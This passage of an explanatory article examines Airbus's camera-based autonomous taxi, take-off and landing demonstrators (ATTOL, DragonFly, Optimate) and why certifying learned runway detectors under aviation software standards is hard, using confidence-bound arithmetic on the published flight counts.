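# Airbus's autonomous taxi, take-off and landing demonstrations and the problem of validating them

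## How airliners land automatically and how aircraft software is approved

From 2018 to 2020, Airbus ran a research project called ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing), in which an A350-1000 airliner taxied, took off and landed using cameras and image recognition. Airbus has since carried out further trials of the same idea, but in June 2026 it still described vision-based landing as far from commercial certification. In a vision-based landing, the aircraft computes its guidance from images taken by its own cameras. This computation usually relies partly on a learned component, which is software trained on data. The main difficulty is showing that such a component is safe enough for passengers. The standard it must meet comes from the automatic landing systems airliners already use and the rules under which regulators approve aircraft software.

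### Landing by radio beam

In an autoland, the autopilot flies the landing. Today it is normally guided by an Instrument Landing System (ILS), a set of radio antennas beside the runway. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, by Airbus's Silicon Valley innovation centre Acubed, explains the system's two main signals. The localizer gives the aircraft's sideways deviation from the runway centreline, and the glideslope gives its vertical deviation from the descent path, which normally slopes at 3 degrees. Each antenna array radiates two overlapping beams that carry different tones. The receiver picks up both tones equally when the aircraft is on the correct path, and one more strongly when it is off the path.

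Both deviations are small angles. The glideslope range is ±0.7 degrees, or about 12 m above or below the path at 1 km from the antenna. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO (1999), requires similar instrument readings to represent similar displacements from the path, regardless of the ground installation. An autopilot can therefore follow the beams in the same way at different airports.

The autopilot first turns onto the localizer, then joins the glideslope and steers to keep the aircraft's deviation from both near zero. Close to the ground it relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height directly. The autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent, lines the aircraft up with the runway and touches down. Some systems keep steering along the centreline during the ground roll. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, counts every sensor, computer, actuator and power supply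 involved as part of the automatic landing system, and requires automatic landings to be at least as safe as manual ones.

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives the numerical limits. The wheels should touch down between 60 m and 823 m past the start of the runway. The outboard landing gear should stay within 21 m of the centreline, which leaves 1.5 m to the edge of a 45 m wide runway. When wind, weight and the other variables follow their expected distributions, the acceptable probability of breaking any one of these limits is one in a million.

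No manufacturer flies enough landings to measure a miss rate of one in a million. A hundred landings without a miss show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%, and showing that it is below one in a million would take around three million. Manufacturers instead simulate landings across the range of conditions, then fly a test programme, typically of 100 landings, to check that the simulation matches the aircraft. This works because engineers can model the inputs, and EASA publishes models of wind, turbulence and the landing signals for this purpose. The appearance of a runway in a camera image depends on far more factors, which are much harder to model.

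Few runways can support an autoland at all. Airbus staff have given two sets of figures:

- Acubed puts the number of airports that Airbus commercial aircraft use at nearly 4,000. Fewer than 1,000 of them have any ILS, and fewer than 100 have the Category III variant, the grade for the lowest visibility, which Acubed treats as necessary for a landing with no pilot input.
- Sébastien Giuliano, ATTOL's project manager, is the source for the figures in Aviation Week's *Airbus Advances Autonomy Project As Part Of Future-Cockpit Concept*: 4,000 airports, 1,000 with an ILS, and "only a few hundred runways" compatible with Airbus's autoland.

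The last two figures may be closer than they look, because one is a count of airports and the other a count of runways, and a large airport can have several equipped runways.

The main reason for the scarcity is money. According to Acubed, few airports can justify the cost of installing and maintaining Category III equipment, so they tend to buy it only where low visibility forces them to. In *LARD*, a paper on a public set of runway images, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) add that automatic landings are confined to bad weather because they reduce the number of aircraft an airport can land per hour. Ground equipment also goes out of service. Aviation Week cites the 2013 crash of a UPS freighter at Birmingham, Alabama, which killed both crew members. The ILS was unavailable, though investigators found that the crew had also failed to set up the flight management computer properly and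 to monitor their altitude.

### Landing by camera

A vision-based system replaces the radio signals with a chain of computations on images from a forward-facing camera. The camera and the software that prepares its images are ordinary, and engineers can get both approved by conventional means.

The runway detector then locates the runway, or points on it, in the image. Ducoffe and colleagues describe the runway by the pixel coordinates of its four corners. Older methods search for straight edges and known patterns with hand-written filters, but they depend heavily on expert assumptions and work poorly when other objects are near the runway. Most current work uses a neural network instead.

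Pose estimation then computes where the aircraft is and how it is oriented relative to the runway. There are six unknowns: three for position and three for the rotation angles (pitch, roll and yaw). If the system knows the true position X of a runway corner from a survey, the corner's pixel coordinates (u, v) follow from the standard camera equation

s · (u, v, 1) = K (R X + t)

where K describes the camera, R and t are the unknown rotation and position, and s is a scale factor. Each corner supplies two equations, so four corners supply eight, in general enough to solve for the six unknowns. This is geometry, with nothing learned in it.

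However, this geometry can turn small errors in the learned step into large errors in position, even when every later step is correct. For example, a runway 45 m wide, seen from 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 km) by a camera with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, is some 24 pixels wide in the image. If a detector gets that width wrong by one pixel, a distance estimate based on it shifts by more than 200 m.

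Guidance uses ordinary trigonometry to convert the pose into the localizer and glideslope deviations that an ILS would have supplied. Finally, the autopilot's control laws, which are also conventional, move the control surfaces to bring those deviations back to zero, much as they do with radio guidance.

The division between learned and conventional steps can vary between designs. Acubed trained a single network to output the runway's outline, its distance and both deviations directly from the image. That network also does pose estimation and part of guidance, which leaves less conventional geometry to check separately.

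### How a network learns to find a runway

A convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images, is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Each layer slides small grids of numbers across the image, multiplying and adding. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to larger shapes such as the outline of a runway. The numbers in the grids are the network's weights, which are set by training. A training program feeds in images paired with ground truth, the correct reference values, and measures the network's error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards the engineers freeze the weights and score the network on a test set of images not used in training.

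Generalisation is the ability to perform well on images outside the training set. Acubed gives two simple examples of failure. A network trained only on sunny weather may struggle with clouds, and one trained on a single runway will overfit, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of that runway and does poorly elsewhere. More images do not necessarily help. Ducoffe and colleagues used only a few hundred per runway because thousands would have been near-copies of each other. They also distinguish between generalising to runways absent from the training data and generalising to real photographs after training on synthetic images, which come from a simulator or mapping tool. A single test score can combine the two, even though success at one does not imply success at the other.

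A test score therefore means little without a statement of the conditions it covers. Engineers call the range of conditions in which they intend a system to work its operational design domain (ODD). The landing cone that Ducoffe and colleagues define is a concrete example. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side of the centreline, with limits on pitch, roll and yaw. For their main task, the runway must also be fully visible and carry standard threshold stripes, in clear daylight without cloud or rain. These conditions are a sensible place to start research, but they exclude the fog for which airports buy Category III equipment.

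### How regulators approve aircraft software

Regulators start from the consequences of a failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one accepted way to comply with the law, gives the US probability limits for large aeroplanes. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, gives the same limit for catastrophic failures under the European rules. A failure's severity also determines the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously a manufacturer must develop the software. The main software standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The last column below shows how many of its objectives apply at each level, according to *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools.

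| Failure class | Effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour | DAL | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
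| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The probabilities are order-of-magnitude figures, averaged over a typical flight. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic one. The FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. For example, two cameras would not count as two safeguards if the same low sun could blind both.

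One failure per billion flight hours is about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying, so testing cannot demonstrate it directly. For hardware, engineers can combine the measured failure rates of individual parts to estimate the rate for a whole system. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code rather than wear, and the FAA accepts that nobody can find these mistakes by testing every possible state of a complex system. It relies instead on development assurance, a planned and documented effort to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. A Level A grade therefore describes how the software was developed and does not show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

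The grade depends on what the aircraft does with the output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a camera system that reads airport signs. The paper would assign it Level D if it only advises the pilot, Level C if it can trigger an alert or automatic braking, and Level B or A if it helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself. By the same reasoning, a runway detector that guides an airliner to touchdown would probably be Level A or B, because the FAA normally classes any failure that prevents a safe landing as catastrophic.

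EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance if the manufacturer satisfies every objective for the assigned level. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind those objectives in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA. In their account, engineers refine the system requirements that concern software into high-level software requirements and check that these are accurate, consistent and traceable to their source. They also develop a software architecture and, from Level C upwards, more detailed low-level requirements. Programmers write code to meet them, and testers check that the finished program meets its requirements, withstands abnormal inputs and runs correctly on the actual computer. Trace data links the requirements to the tests.

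Suppose one requirement is that the autopilot must warn the crew when the localizer deviation stays above a set value for two seconds. A reviewer can find the lines of code that make the comparison and the tests that try values just below and just above the limit. A reviewer can also trace code back to the requirements, and a line that serves no requirement is a defect. Testers also measure coverage, which is how much of the code's structure their tests have exercised. At Level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

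EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) distinguishes verification, which checks that a product meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements are correct and complete. Holloway and Graydon point out that even conventional software can satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to do its job if those requirements poorly described what the system needed. They also found that DO-178C often gives no explicit reason why meeting a particular group of objectives should be enough.

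A trained network fits this chain badly, and Dmitriev and colleagues name traceability, explainability and coverage as the main conflicts. The training images replace detailed written requirements, so nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement or use it to explain why the network placed a runway corner where it did. Coverage also means much less, because one image can exercise nearly all of the network's code and show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

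## What the ATTOL flights of 2018 to 2020 showed

ATTOL did not have to solve most of these approval problems because it was a demonstrator, a research project that shows a technology working on test equipment without seeking approval for it. Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) gives the launch date as 1 June 2018. The project aimed to find out quickly whether an aircraft could navigate an airport by image recognition, without an ILS or similar ground equipment.

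### The project and its flight record

Airbus staff differed on what the technology was for. Giuliano, the project manager, stressed cost in AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project*, saying that aircraft can already land themselves, but only with outside help from an ILS or GPS, and that on-board equipment would avoid the cost of that infrastructure. Pascal Traverse, who managed autonomy technology at Airbus, told Aviation Week that the goal was to give pilots more time for decisions, and that smaller crews were not an objective. Acubed's *Automatic Takeoff, Wayfinder, and the Next Generation of Aircraft* goes further and looks forward to single-pilot and self-piloted airliners as the norm. A system flying without pilots would need more evidence than one supervised by two attentive pilots, who can catch some of its mistakes.

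Airbus UpNext, the company's organisation for demonstrators, led the work. In its closing announcement of June 2020, Airbus (2020) also credits its own engineering teams, Airbus Defence and Space, Airbus China, Acubed's Project Wayfinder and ONERA, the French national aerospace laboratory. Giuliano said in Avionics International's *Airbus ATTOL Project Lead Describes Technology Behind Vision-based A350 Takeoff* (2020) that ONERA was a subcontractor and worked mostly on data fusion, which combines measurements from the images with those the aircraft already makes. The only avionics Airbus changed was the flight control computer. The cameras fed a separate demonstration computer, which was not avionics grade.

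Three sets of flights are on record:

- On 18 December 2019, a crew of five made eight automatic take-offs at Toulouse-Blagnac airport in four and a half hours, according to Airbus (2020).
- In mid-January 2020, the aircraft made five automatic landings on two runways, as Aviation Week reported.
- On 24 April 2020, again at Toulouse-Blagnac, the aircraft taxied, took off and landed under automatic visual guidance. The date comes from Warwick, in *Airbus Looks To Autonomy Applications Beyond ATTOL Project*, who counts six dedicated test flights over the preceding nine months.

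Other accounts of the last flight disagree on details. Georgia Tech's *The June test of the Wayfinder software was first-ever automated taxi, take-off* (2020) places it in June, probably because Airbus announced the end of the project that month. Avionics International's *Airbus Concludes ATTOL Project That Featured ‘World-First’ Automated Takeoffs and Landings* (2020) connects the landing with a flight to Beijing to collect medical supplies. Wayfinder's head, Arne Stoschek, puts it in Toulouse in April, as Warwick does. A supply run would also be an odd choice for a first automatic landing.

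Airbus reports over 500 test flights, of which about 450 collected video and six tested autonomy, each with five take-offs and landings. That leaves more than 40 flights without a stated purpose. The December session had eight take-offs, so "five per flight" must be rounded if that session was one of the six. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), a paper with several Airbus co-authors, gives 400 video flights rather than 450 and describes the aircraft as "in operation". If these were ordinary flights, the video may cover far more airports and weather than the autonomy tests did, but the system did not fly the aircraft on them.

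### How the aircraft took off

Before each take-off, the pilots lined the aircraft up on the runway. In Airbus's published account, test pilot Yann Beaufils says they engaged the autopilot while waiting for clearance, then moved the throttle levers to the take-off setting and monitored the aircraft. The aircraft accelerated along the centreline, raised its nose at the speed the crew had entered, and left the ground a few seconds later.

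A forward-looking camera on top of the instrument panel supplied the steering information. According to Aviation Week, the software detected lines that converge towards a vanishing point and deduced the centreline from them. Airbus has not published its formulas, but the geometry is standard. Suppose the camera points along the runway from a height h, at a distance y to the right of the centreline. A point on the centreline at distance z ahead then appears in the image at

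u = −f · y / z (sideways) and v = f · h / z (below the horizon)

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Dividing the first by the second gives u/v = −y/h. The distance z has dropped out, so the whole centreline appears as one straight line whose tilt depends only on the sideways offset and the camera height. The edges of the runway run parallel to the centreline and meet it at the same vanishing point. If the nose points slightly left or right of the runway direction, that point moves sideways in the image, which gives the heading error as well.

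On the ground, the centreline's tilt in the camera image is a strong signal. With the camera 6 m above the runway, an offset of 4 m tilts the line by about 34 degrees. On approach, 3 nautical miles out and about 290 m up, the same offset tilts it by less than 1 degree. This is one reason steering a take-off by camera is easier than steering an approach. Oktay Arslan, an Acubed engineer who worked on the project, told Georgia Tech that landing was the hardest of the three phases to automate.

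The December test began with the aircraft deliberately 4 m to one side of the centreline. This was a sensible precaution against a misleading result, because an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead may stay near it for a while without any useful steering. When the crew released the brakes, the aircraft steered towards the centreline as it accelerated. In a video that Airbus released, the copilot reports that the aircraft is converging, then overshooting, then coming back.

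Some overshoot is normal in a feedback system. To reduce its offset, the aircraft has to point slightly across the runway, and if it still points that way when it reaches the centreline, it crosses to the other side and the control law must bring it back. Delay makes this harder, because the command responds to where the aircraft was when the camera took the picture. *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner* (Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues, 2024), a paper by ONERA and Airbus researchers, notes that image processing always introduces some delay. The recovery shows that the loop was stable enough on that run. Airbus has not said how far the aircraft overshot, or how the overshoot varied over the eight take-offs.

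At the preset speed, ATTOL's control law raised the nose, and the autopilot then took over in an existing mode. The new part of the system therefore controlled the aircraft only from brake release to just after rotation.

By then the cockpit camera was pointing at the sky. For this stage, Giuliano proposed using a second camera, which Airbus already fits under the nose section to monitor the main landing gear. It faces backwards and can follow the centreline behind the aircraft. He also presented it as the answer to glare, since the fuselage shields it from the sun. Low sun is unlikely to blind both cameras at once, which is the kind of independence the FAA asks for. However, the rearward camera sees the runway only when the aircraft is on or above it, so it cannot replace a forward camera blinded by glare during the approach.

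### How the aircraft landed

In the January trials, the crew flew the first part of the approach and aligned the aircraft with the centreline. They then cut off the GPS and ILS receivers, and the aircraft landed using visual cues. After touchdown the system kept correcting the aircraft's alignment as it slowed. On the fifth landing, Airbus also connected the system to brake-to-vacate, an existing function that controls braking so that the aircraft reaches a chosen runway exit at the right speed. Aviation Week reports that the combination worked.

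Switching off the receivers was a good test of whether the guidance could work without the equipment it was meant to replace, because it had no radio beam or satellite position to fall back on. But the camera was not the only remaining source of information. An airliner also carries inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and can be used to update a known position for a short time. Georgia Tech's description of ATTOL mentions these sensors alongside the cameras, and ONERA's job was to fuse the two kinds of data. How much the landings relied on the camera therefore depends partly on how long the aircraft flew after the crew switched off the receivers, and Airbus has not published the height or distance at which they did so.

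In January the pilots also lined the aircraft up with the runway before the system took over. A complete system must do this itself, after finding the right runway among roads, taxiways and parallel runways and deciding that it has found it. Airbus lists late runway alignments, adverse weather and airfields without equipment among the problems it left for DragonFly, its follow-on project.

Aviation Week took the use of two runways to mean that the system adapted to different visual surroundings. The flights give some support for this, since a system tuned to one runway could have failed on the other. But two runways are a very small sample of the thousands that Airbus aircraft use, and if they were the parallel runways at Toulouse, they also shared the same countryside and weather.

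It is unclear how the January landings differed from the one in April. In mid-January, Airbus said it still hoped to achieve automatic visual landing by mid-2020, and its technology chief, Grazia Vittadini, later called the April result the first fully automatic vision-based taxi and landing. Airbus may have wanted to count only a complete sequence from taxi to landing. Alternatively, the software may have changed, as the evidence on Acubed's role suggests.

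### Which parts were learned

The early press accounts describe finding converging lines, a classic image-processing task that needs no machine learning. ATTOL's partners had conventional tools for it. Airbus Defence and Space's *Method and device for image-assisted runway localization*, a patent filed years before ATTOL, describes one of them. A simple filter picks out the places where brightness changes sharply from left to right, such as the edges of painted markings. The software then compares each row of the filtered image with its own mirror image. Runway markings are symmetrical, so the best match occurs when the mirror axis lies on the centreline. The software then finds the straight line that fits the most axis positions across all the rows. Fog or a change of light usually affects both halves of the runway equally, so it should not shift the result much.

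Kraïem and colleagues built a landing system around an adapted version of this method. Their software fuses the detected line with inertial and other data, computes localizer and glideslope deviations, and feeds these to the kind of autopilot that already follows an ILS, so that manufacturers could keep guidance laws that regulators have already certified. They leave neural networks to future work, and they cite an internal Airbus description of ATTOL's landing function from 2020, which two of them helped to write. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that ATTOL used a similar conventional detector at some stage. Kraïem and colleagues never say that their method flew on the A350, and they tested it only in a simulator.

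Acubed's accounts give evidence of a learned component only for the last flight. After the December take-offs, Acubed wrote that the technology aligned with its own work, which suggests that it had not supplied the software. After the April flight, Stoschek, in *Closed Loop Autonomous Flight Milestone [VIDEO]*, says that Wayfinder's software guided the aircraft "for the first time". Arslan told Georgia Tech that the software was called the Neural Landing System, and described it as deep-learning software that detects the runway and works out where the aircraft is relative to it. A picture from Airbus that Warwick published shows a box around the runway. The caption says that image-recognition software derived the box and that the aircraft used it for guidance. Wayfinder had trained its network to draw such boxes.

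These accounts make it very likely that a learned runway detector was in the control loop for the April landing, meaning that its output moved the aircraft. Earlier versions may have run alongside without steering anything. The published accounts do not establish whether a learned detector was in the loop for the December take-offs and the January landings. Aviation Week's article from that period reports that some of the algorithms used machine learning, but does not identify them. Vittadini, speaking to an American audience about Airbus's Silicon Valley work, said that the "very same algorithms" made ATTOL possible, but that remark is too general to show which software was used on a particular flight. Nobody has described how the aircraft found its way along the taxiways in April.

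Part of the control loop was almost certainly conventional throughout. The autopilot mode that took over after take-off already existed, and no account suggests that Airbus trained a network to move the control surfaces. Airbus has not said whether the network's estimates went directly to guidance, or whether the fusion software could override them when they disagreed with the inertial sensors. This is the most important unknown, because a bad detection would have very different consequences in the two cases.

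### What Airbus did not publish

Airbus announced that the aircraft "performed as expected", but it has released almost none of the data an outside engineer would need to check this. The missing items include:

- the distribution of sideways and vertical errors during the approaches, and where the wheels touched down
- how often pilots took over, and why
- the weather, light and wind on each flight
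- runs that the crew abandoned, or that Airbus left out of its totals
- how often the software lost the runway, and what the aircraft did next
- changes to the software between flights

Vittadini told her audience that the hardest part was persuading the pilots to keep their hands off the throttle. That suggests the pilots mostly did so, but it is an anecdote and includes no count of interventions.

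Such figures are not difficult to present. For their simulated landings in clear daylight, Kraïem and colleagues report a sideways error centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m, and a vertical error averaging 0.8 m. They also report that darker images made the system slower to line up, with touchdowns up to about 3 m off the centreline. A company has commercial reasons to keep the equivalent figures from a real aircraft private, and no duty to release them for a demonstrator. But without them, the public evidence from ATTOL consists of the number of flights and the statement that they went well.

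### What a run of successful landings can prove

The ATTOL flights showed that a camera, a computer and a set of control laws can work together fast enough to land a large airliner with real vibration, light and delays. This had been an open question, and a single success was enough to settle it. In Georgia Tech's article, Panagiotis Tsiotras, Arslan's former thesis adviser, drew the broader conclusion that learned components can be part of safety-critical control loops. He is right that such a loop can work, but the number of landings strictly limits what the flights can show about how reliably it works.

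Suppose that the system has the same probability p of failing on every landing, and that one landing has no influence on the next. The probability that n landings in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a perfect run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 30 landings on the six test flights succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. That result is compatible with a system that fails nearly once in ten landings. The true rate could be far lower, but 30 landings are too few to establish that. A system that failed once in 100 landings would have a 74% chance of completing 30 without a failure.

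Thirty is also a generous count, because some of the six flights probably took place before the system had landed the aircraft at all. The flights covered the nine months up to April 2020, but the first automatic take-off came in December and the first reported automatic landings in January. The table applies the same formula to other counts. It assumes no failures in each case and, for April, the five landings per flight that Airbus describes.

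| What counts as a trial | Number | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every landing on the six test flights | 30 | 9.5% |
| January landings plus five in April | 10 | 26% |
| December take-offs | 8 | 31% |
| Each of the six flights as a whole | 6 | 39% |
| Five April landings with Wayfinder's software | 5 | 45% |

The last row is the most relevant to the learned component, because April is the only time Acubed says its software guided the aircraft. The bounds also assume no failures. One failure in 30 landings would raise the first figure from 9.5% to about 15%, so the missing record of pilot interventions matters.

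Regulators tolerate a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a five-hour flight with one landing, that allows at most 5 catastrophic failures per billion landings, even if the landing system is allotted all of the flight's permitted risk. The bound of 9.5% is about 19 million times higher. To lower it to the tolerated rate through flights alone, Airbus would need about 600 million landings without a failure.

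The conclusion holds even though not every failure of the system would be catastrophic, since a pilot might take over or the aircraft might come down safely a few metres off the centreline. Kraïem and colleagues put the fatal accident rate of the latest generation of airliners at about one in 20 million flights. A landing system that failed a thousand times as often, once in 20,000 landings, would still complete 30 landings without a failure 99.85% of the time.

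The calculation also assumes that the trials were independent and representative, and both assumptions make ATTOL look more reliable. Landings on the same day share light, weather, runway and software. If low sun causes detector errors, it may do so on all five landings, while on an overcast day all five may succeed without revealing the problem. The table therefore includes a row that treats each flight as one trial. If Airbus changed the software between flights, the earlier landings tested a different system.

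Representative trials would reflect the mix of runways and conditions that the system would meet in service. The known flights took place over a few months, with a test crew on board and, at least in January, with the aircraft already lined up. Asked about fog, Giuliano said that ATTOL could use sensors outside the visible spectrum, but this was a possible extension rather than a result. *TRT* (2021), by the French simulation company OKTAL-SE, describes a later project with Airbus and ONERA, sponsored by the French civil aviation authority, to adapt the ATTOL experiments to night, poor visibility and fog with infrared sensors. A bound calculated from the flights of 2019 and 2020 does not apply to landings in those conditions.

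In conventional autoland, simulation makes up for the shortage of test landings, but Airbus has published no such simulation for ATTOL. In the later project, OKTAL-SE's tasks included qualifying a physics-based simulation of what the sensors would detect, using a synthetic copy of Toulouse-Blagnac, and connecting simulated images to the landing software in a closed loop.

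## Airbus's later demonstrations in the air and on the ground

After ATTOL, Airbus UpNext ran three more demonstrators that used similar sensors. DragonFly flew on an A350-1000, Auto'Mate dealt with air-to-air refuelling, and Optimate tested automated taxiing, mostly with a truck. Together they covered more of a flight than ATTOL did, from diversion in cruise to the route between runway and gate. However, Airbus's public accounts give no figures for landing errors, detection rates or pilot interventions, so they add little evidence of how reliably a camera can land an airliner.

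### DragonFly and the emergency landing

Airbus launched DragonFly in November 2020. Airbus (2023) announced tests of three functions on the A350-1000: emergency diversion in cruise, automatic landing and taxi assistance. The length of the campaign is unclear, because in January 2023 Airbus wrote both that testing had started and that it had entered its final three months.

The diversion function is meant for a crew that can no longer fly the aircraft. Airbus' *Could the humble dragonfly help pilots during flight* (2023) describes software that detects the problem and selects the most suitable airport based on terrain, weather and restricted airspace. Airbus tested it by simulating an incapacitated crew member, and reports that the aircraft generated a new route and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. This tested planning and communication, and a poor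 runway detector would not have changed the result.

Still, a landing function reserved for emergencies could be much less reliable than one used on every flight. If both pilots became unable to fly once in ten million flight hours, and the automatic landing then failed one time in a hundred, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is the limit for a catastrophic failure. These inputs are only illustrative. The manufacturer would also have to show that the system almost never takes control from a healthy crew. Airbus wants more than an emergency system, though, and hopes DragonFly's technology will eventually let aircraft land at any airport, whatever equipment is on the ground. Routine use would remove most of the allowance for failed landings.

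For DragonFly's landing function, Airbus describes a combination of sensors, computer vision and guidance calculations intended for low visibility and difficult weather. It reports that the technology assisted the pilots during landing. It does not say how many landings were made, what the weather was, whether camera images were used to steer the aircraft, or whether the runway detector used machine learning. Airbus also announced a new project to prepare the next generation of vision algorithms for landing and taxiing.

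The taxi function gave the crew audio alerts about obstacles, helped them control their speed and used an airport map to direct them to the runway. Airbus tested it in real conditions at Toulouse-Blagnac. Because it assisted the pilots, it was more modest than the automatic taxiing that Airbus had reported for ATTOL's last flight.

Auto'Mate, a parallel project with Airbus Defence and Space, worked on autonomous air-to-air refuelling. It combined AI algorithms with several types of camera, precise satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Airbus counts all of these among the technologies for vision-based landing.

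### Optimate's cockpit on wheels

Airbus's pages give different start years for Optimate. In June 2026 Airbus gave 2023, but its overview of UpNext's projects, *Pioneering the future of flight*, gives 2024. Press reports also differ, with Aerospace America giving late 2023 and FlightGlobal (2025) giving May 2024. The likely explanation is that work began in late 2023 and Airbus announced the tests the following May. Massy-Beresford and Flottau reported in *Airbus Targets Automated Taxiing Operations With Optimate Project* that UpNext had been working on Optimate for more than five months when it showed the truck.

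Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a flight, but pilots still steer them by hand on the ground, following routes that controllers read out by radio. Optimate's software was meant to stop an aircraft from leaving the taxiway or crossing a runway in front of oncoming traffic. Jonathan Rigaud, who led the project, compared these functions to cruise control, lane assist and automatic braking in cars. A virtual assistant was also meant to interpret controllers' clearances, but the pilots would continue to make the decisions.

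UpNext tested all this in an electric truck the size of a delivery van. The truck has a steering wheel for the road, and a button switches it to a simulated aircraft mode. Two pilots then use Airbus controls, including the tiller that steers an airliner's nose wheel, while an engineer monitors the sensors from the back. Airbus (2024) lists lidar, external cameras, GPS and inertial sensors among the equipment, and the truck also carries radar.

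Aeva, which supplied some of the lidar units, says they have a range of up to 500 m. Its lidar sweeps the frequency of a laser and compares the returning light with the light it is sending out. The difference gives both an object's distance and the speed at which it is approaching or receding. At a taxi speed of 20 knots, 500 m allows nearly 50 seconds to react to a stationary obstacle. Lidar also complements a camera because it can detect a solid object ahead even if a neural network fails to identify it.

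Pierre Bizet, a pilot and engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that avoiding collisions on the ground requires positions accurate to the centimetre, whereas metres are enough in the air. This precision is needed because the wings are so long. An A350's wingspan is 64.7 m, so each wingtip is more than 32 m from the aircraft's centreline. If the system's estimate of the heading is off by one degree, its estimate of the wingtip's position is off by more than half a metre. An error of a tenth of a degree still shifts it by about 6 cm.

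Rigaud told FlightGlobal that one of the project's main findings was that GPS is not robust enough for this and lacks sufficient integrity, meaning how far users can trust a position and rely on a warning when it is wrong. He told Min (2026), in *Airbus at Vivatech*, that UpNext was therefore testing visual navigation on the ground, quantum sensors that measure acceleration very precisely, and ways of combining several sources.

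### The trials at Toulouse and Paris

The truck first ran at UpNext's headquarters near Toulouse, then at Toulouse-Blagnac, and later at Paris Charles de Gaulle, which has more than 115 km of taxiways. In Paris it used the call sign OPTI-1 and a transponder that broadcast its position. Controllers saw it on their screens as an aircraft or as a ground vehicle, depending on the test. The crew pushed back from terminal gates and followed taxi instructions through traffic. They also tried software that predicted congestion and proposed routes, but controllers made the final choice.

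FlightGlobal reported more than 150 hours of testing in 2025. When the Charles de Gaulle tests ended, Aerospace America gave a total of 250 hours, including those at Toulouse. By June 2026 Rigaud was citing more than 400 hours. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) gives a final figure of 500. In 2024 Airbus had expected the truck to perform thousands of hours of tests.

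These totals show how much testing Airbus did, not how well the software performed. Airbus declined to give Aerospace America any initial results from Charles de Gaulle or to describe its metrics for success, so an outsider cannot tell what the software's targets were or whether it met them. Even 500 hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about six per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence.

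### What a truck can stand in for

Airbus chose a truck because it costs less to run than a test aircraft, emits less CO₂ and leaves test pilots free for other work. Bizet described it as a step between a simulator and the A350. The truck exposes the sensors to real rain, glare, signs and moving aircraft, which are difficult to simulate, and puts the software in traffic that the engineers do not control. It also lets them test procedures, such as whether a crew can follow a changed taxi clearance while the automation is steering. Because the A350's wings exist only in the software, engineers can try tight gaps without risking a real wingtip.

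But a truck does not move like an airliner. In a turn, the main wheels of any vehicle cut inside the path of the front wheels. For a long, steady turn in which the front wheels follow a circle of radius R, the main wheels run closer to the centre by

R − √(R² − L²)

where L is the distance between front and main wheels. On an A350-1000, L is about 32 m, so in a turn with a 60 m radius the main wheels run about 9 m inside the nose wheel. On a van with an L of 4 m, the difference is 13 cm. Steering that keeps the truck neatly on a taxiway could put the airliner's main wheels on the grass. An A350-1000 can also weigh more than 300 tonnes, and it responds differently to its brakes and engines.

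The truck's cameras also sit lower than the cockpit. At 3 m, a plausible height for a van, the 4 m offset of ATTOL's take-off test would tilt the centreline in the image by about 53 degrees, rather than 34. Engineers can correct the conventional geometry by changing one number, but a neural network trained on images from the truck may have learned the lower viewpoint, so they would need to test it again from cockpit height.

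The truck is least useful for testing landing. It never captures the view of a runway from 3 nautical miles away, and it cannot test the flare or the touchdown. Lidar cannot replace cameras at that distance. An airliner approaching at 140 knots comes within 500 m of its touchdown point only about seven seconds before reaching it, at a height of about 26 m. Until then, a landing without radio or satellite guidance depends mainly on the cameras.

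### Whether the A350 mission took place

Tests on a real A350 could close several of these gaps, and Airbus planned to finish Optimate with a fully automated gate-to-gate mission on one. The timetable slipped:

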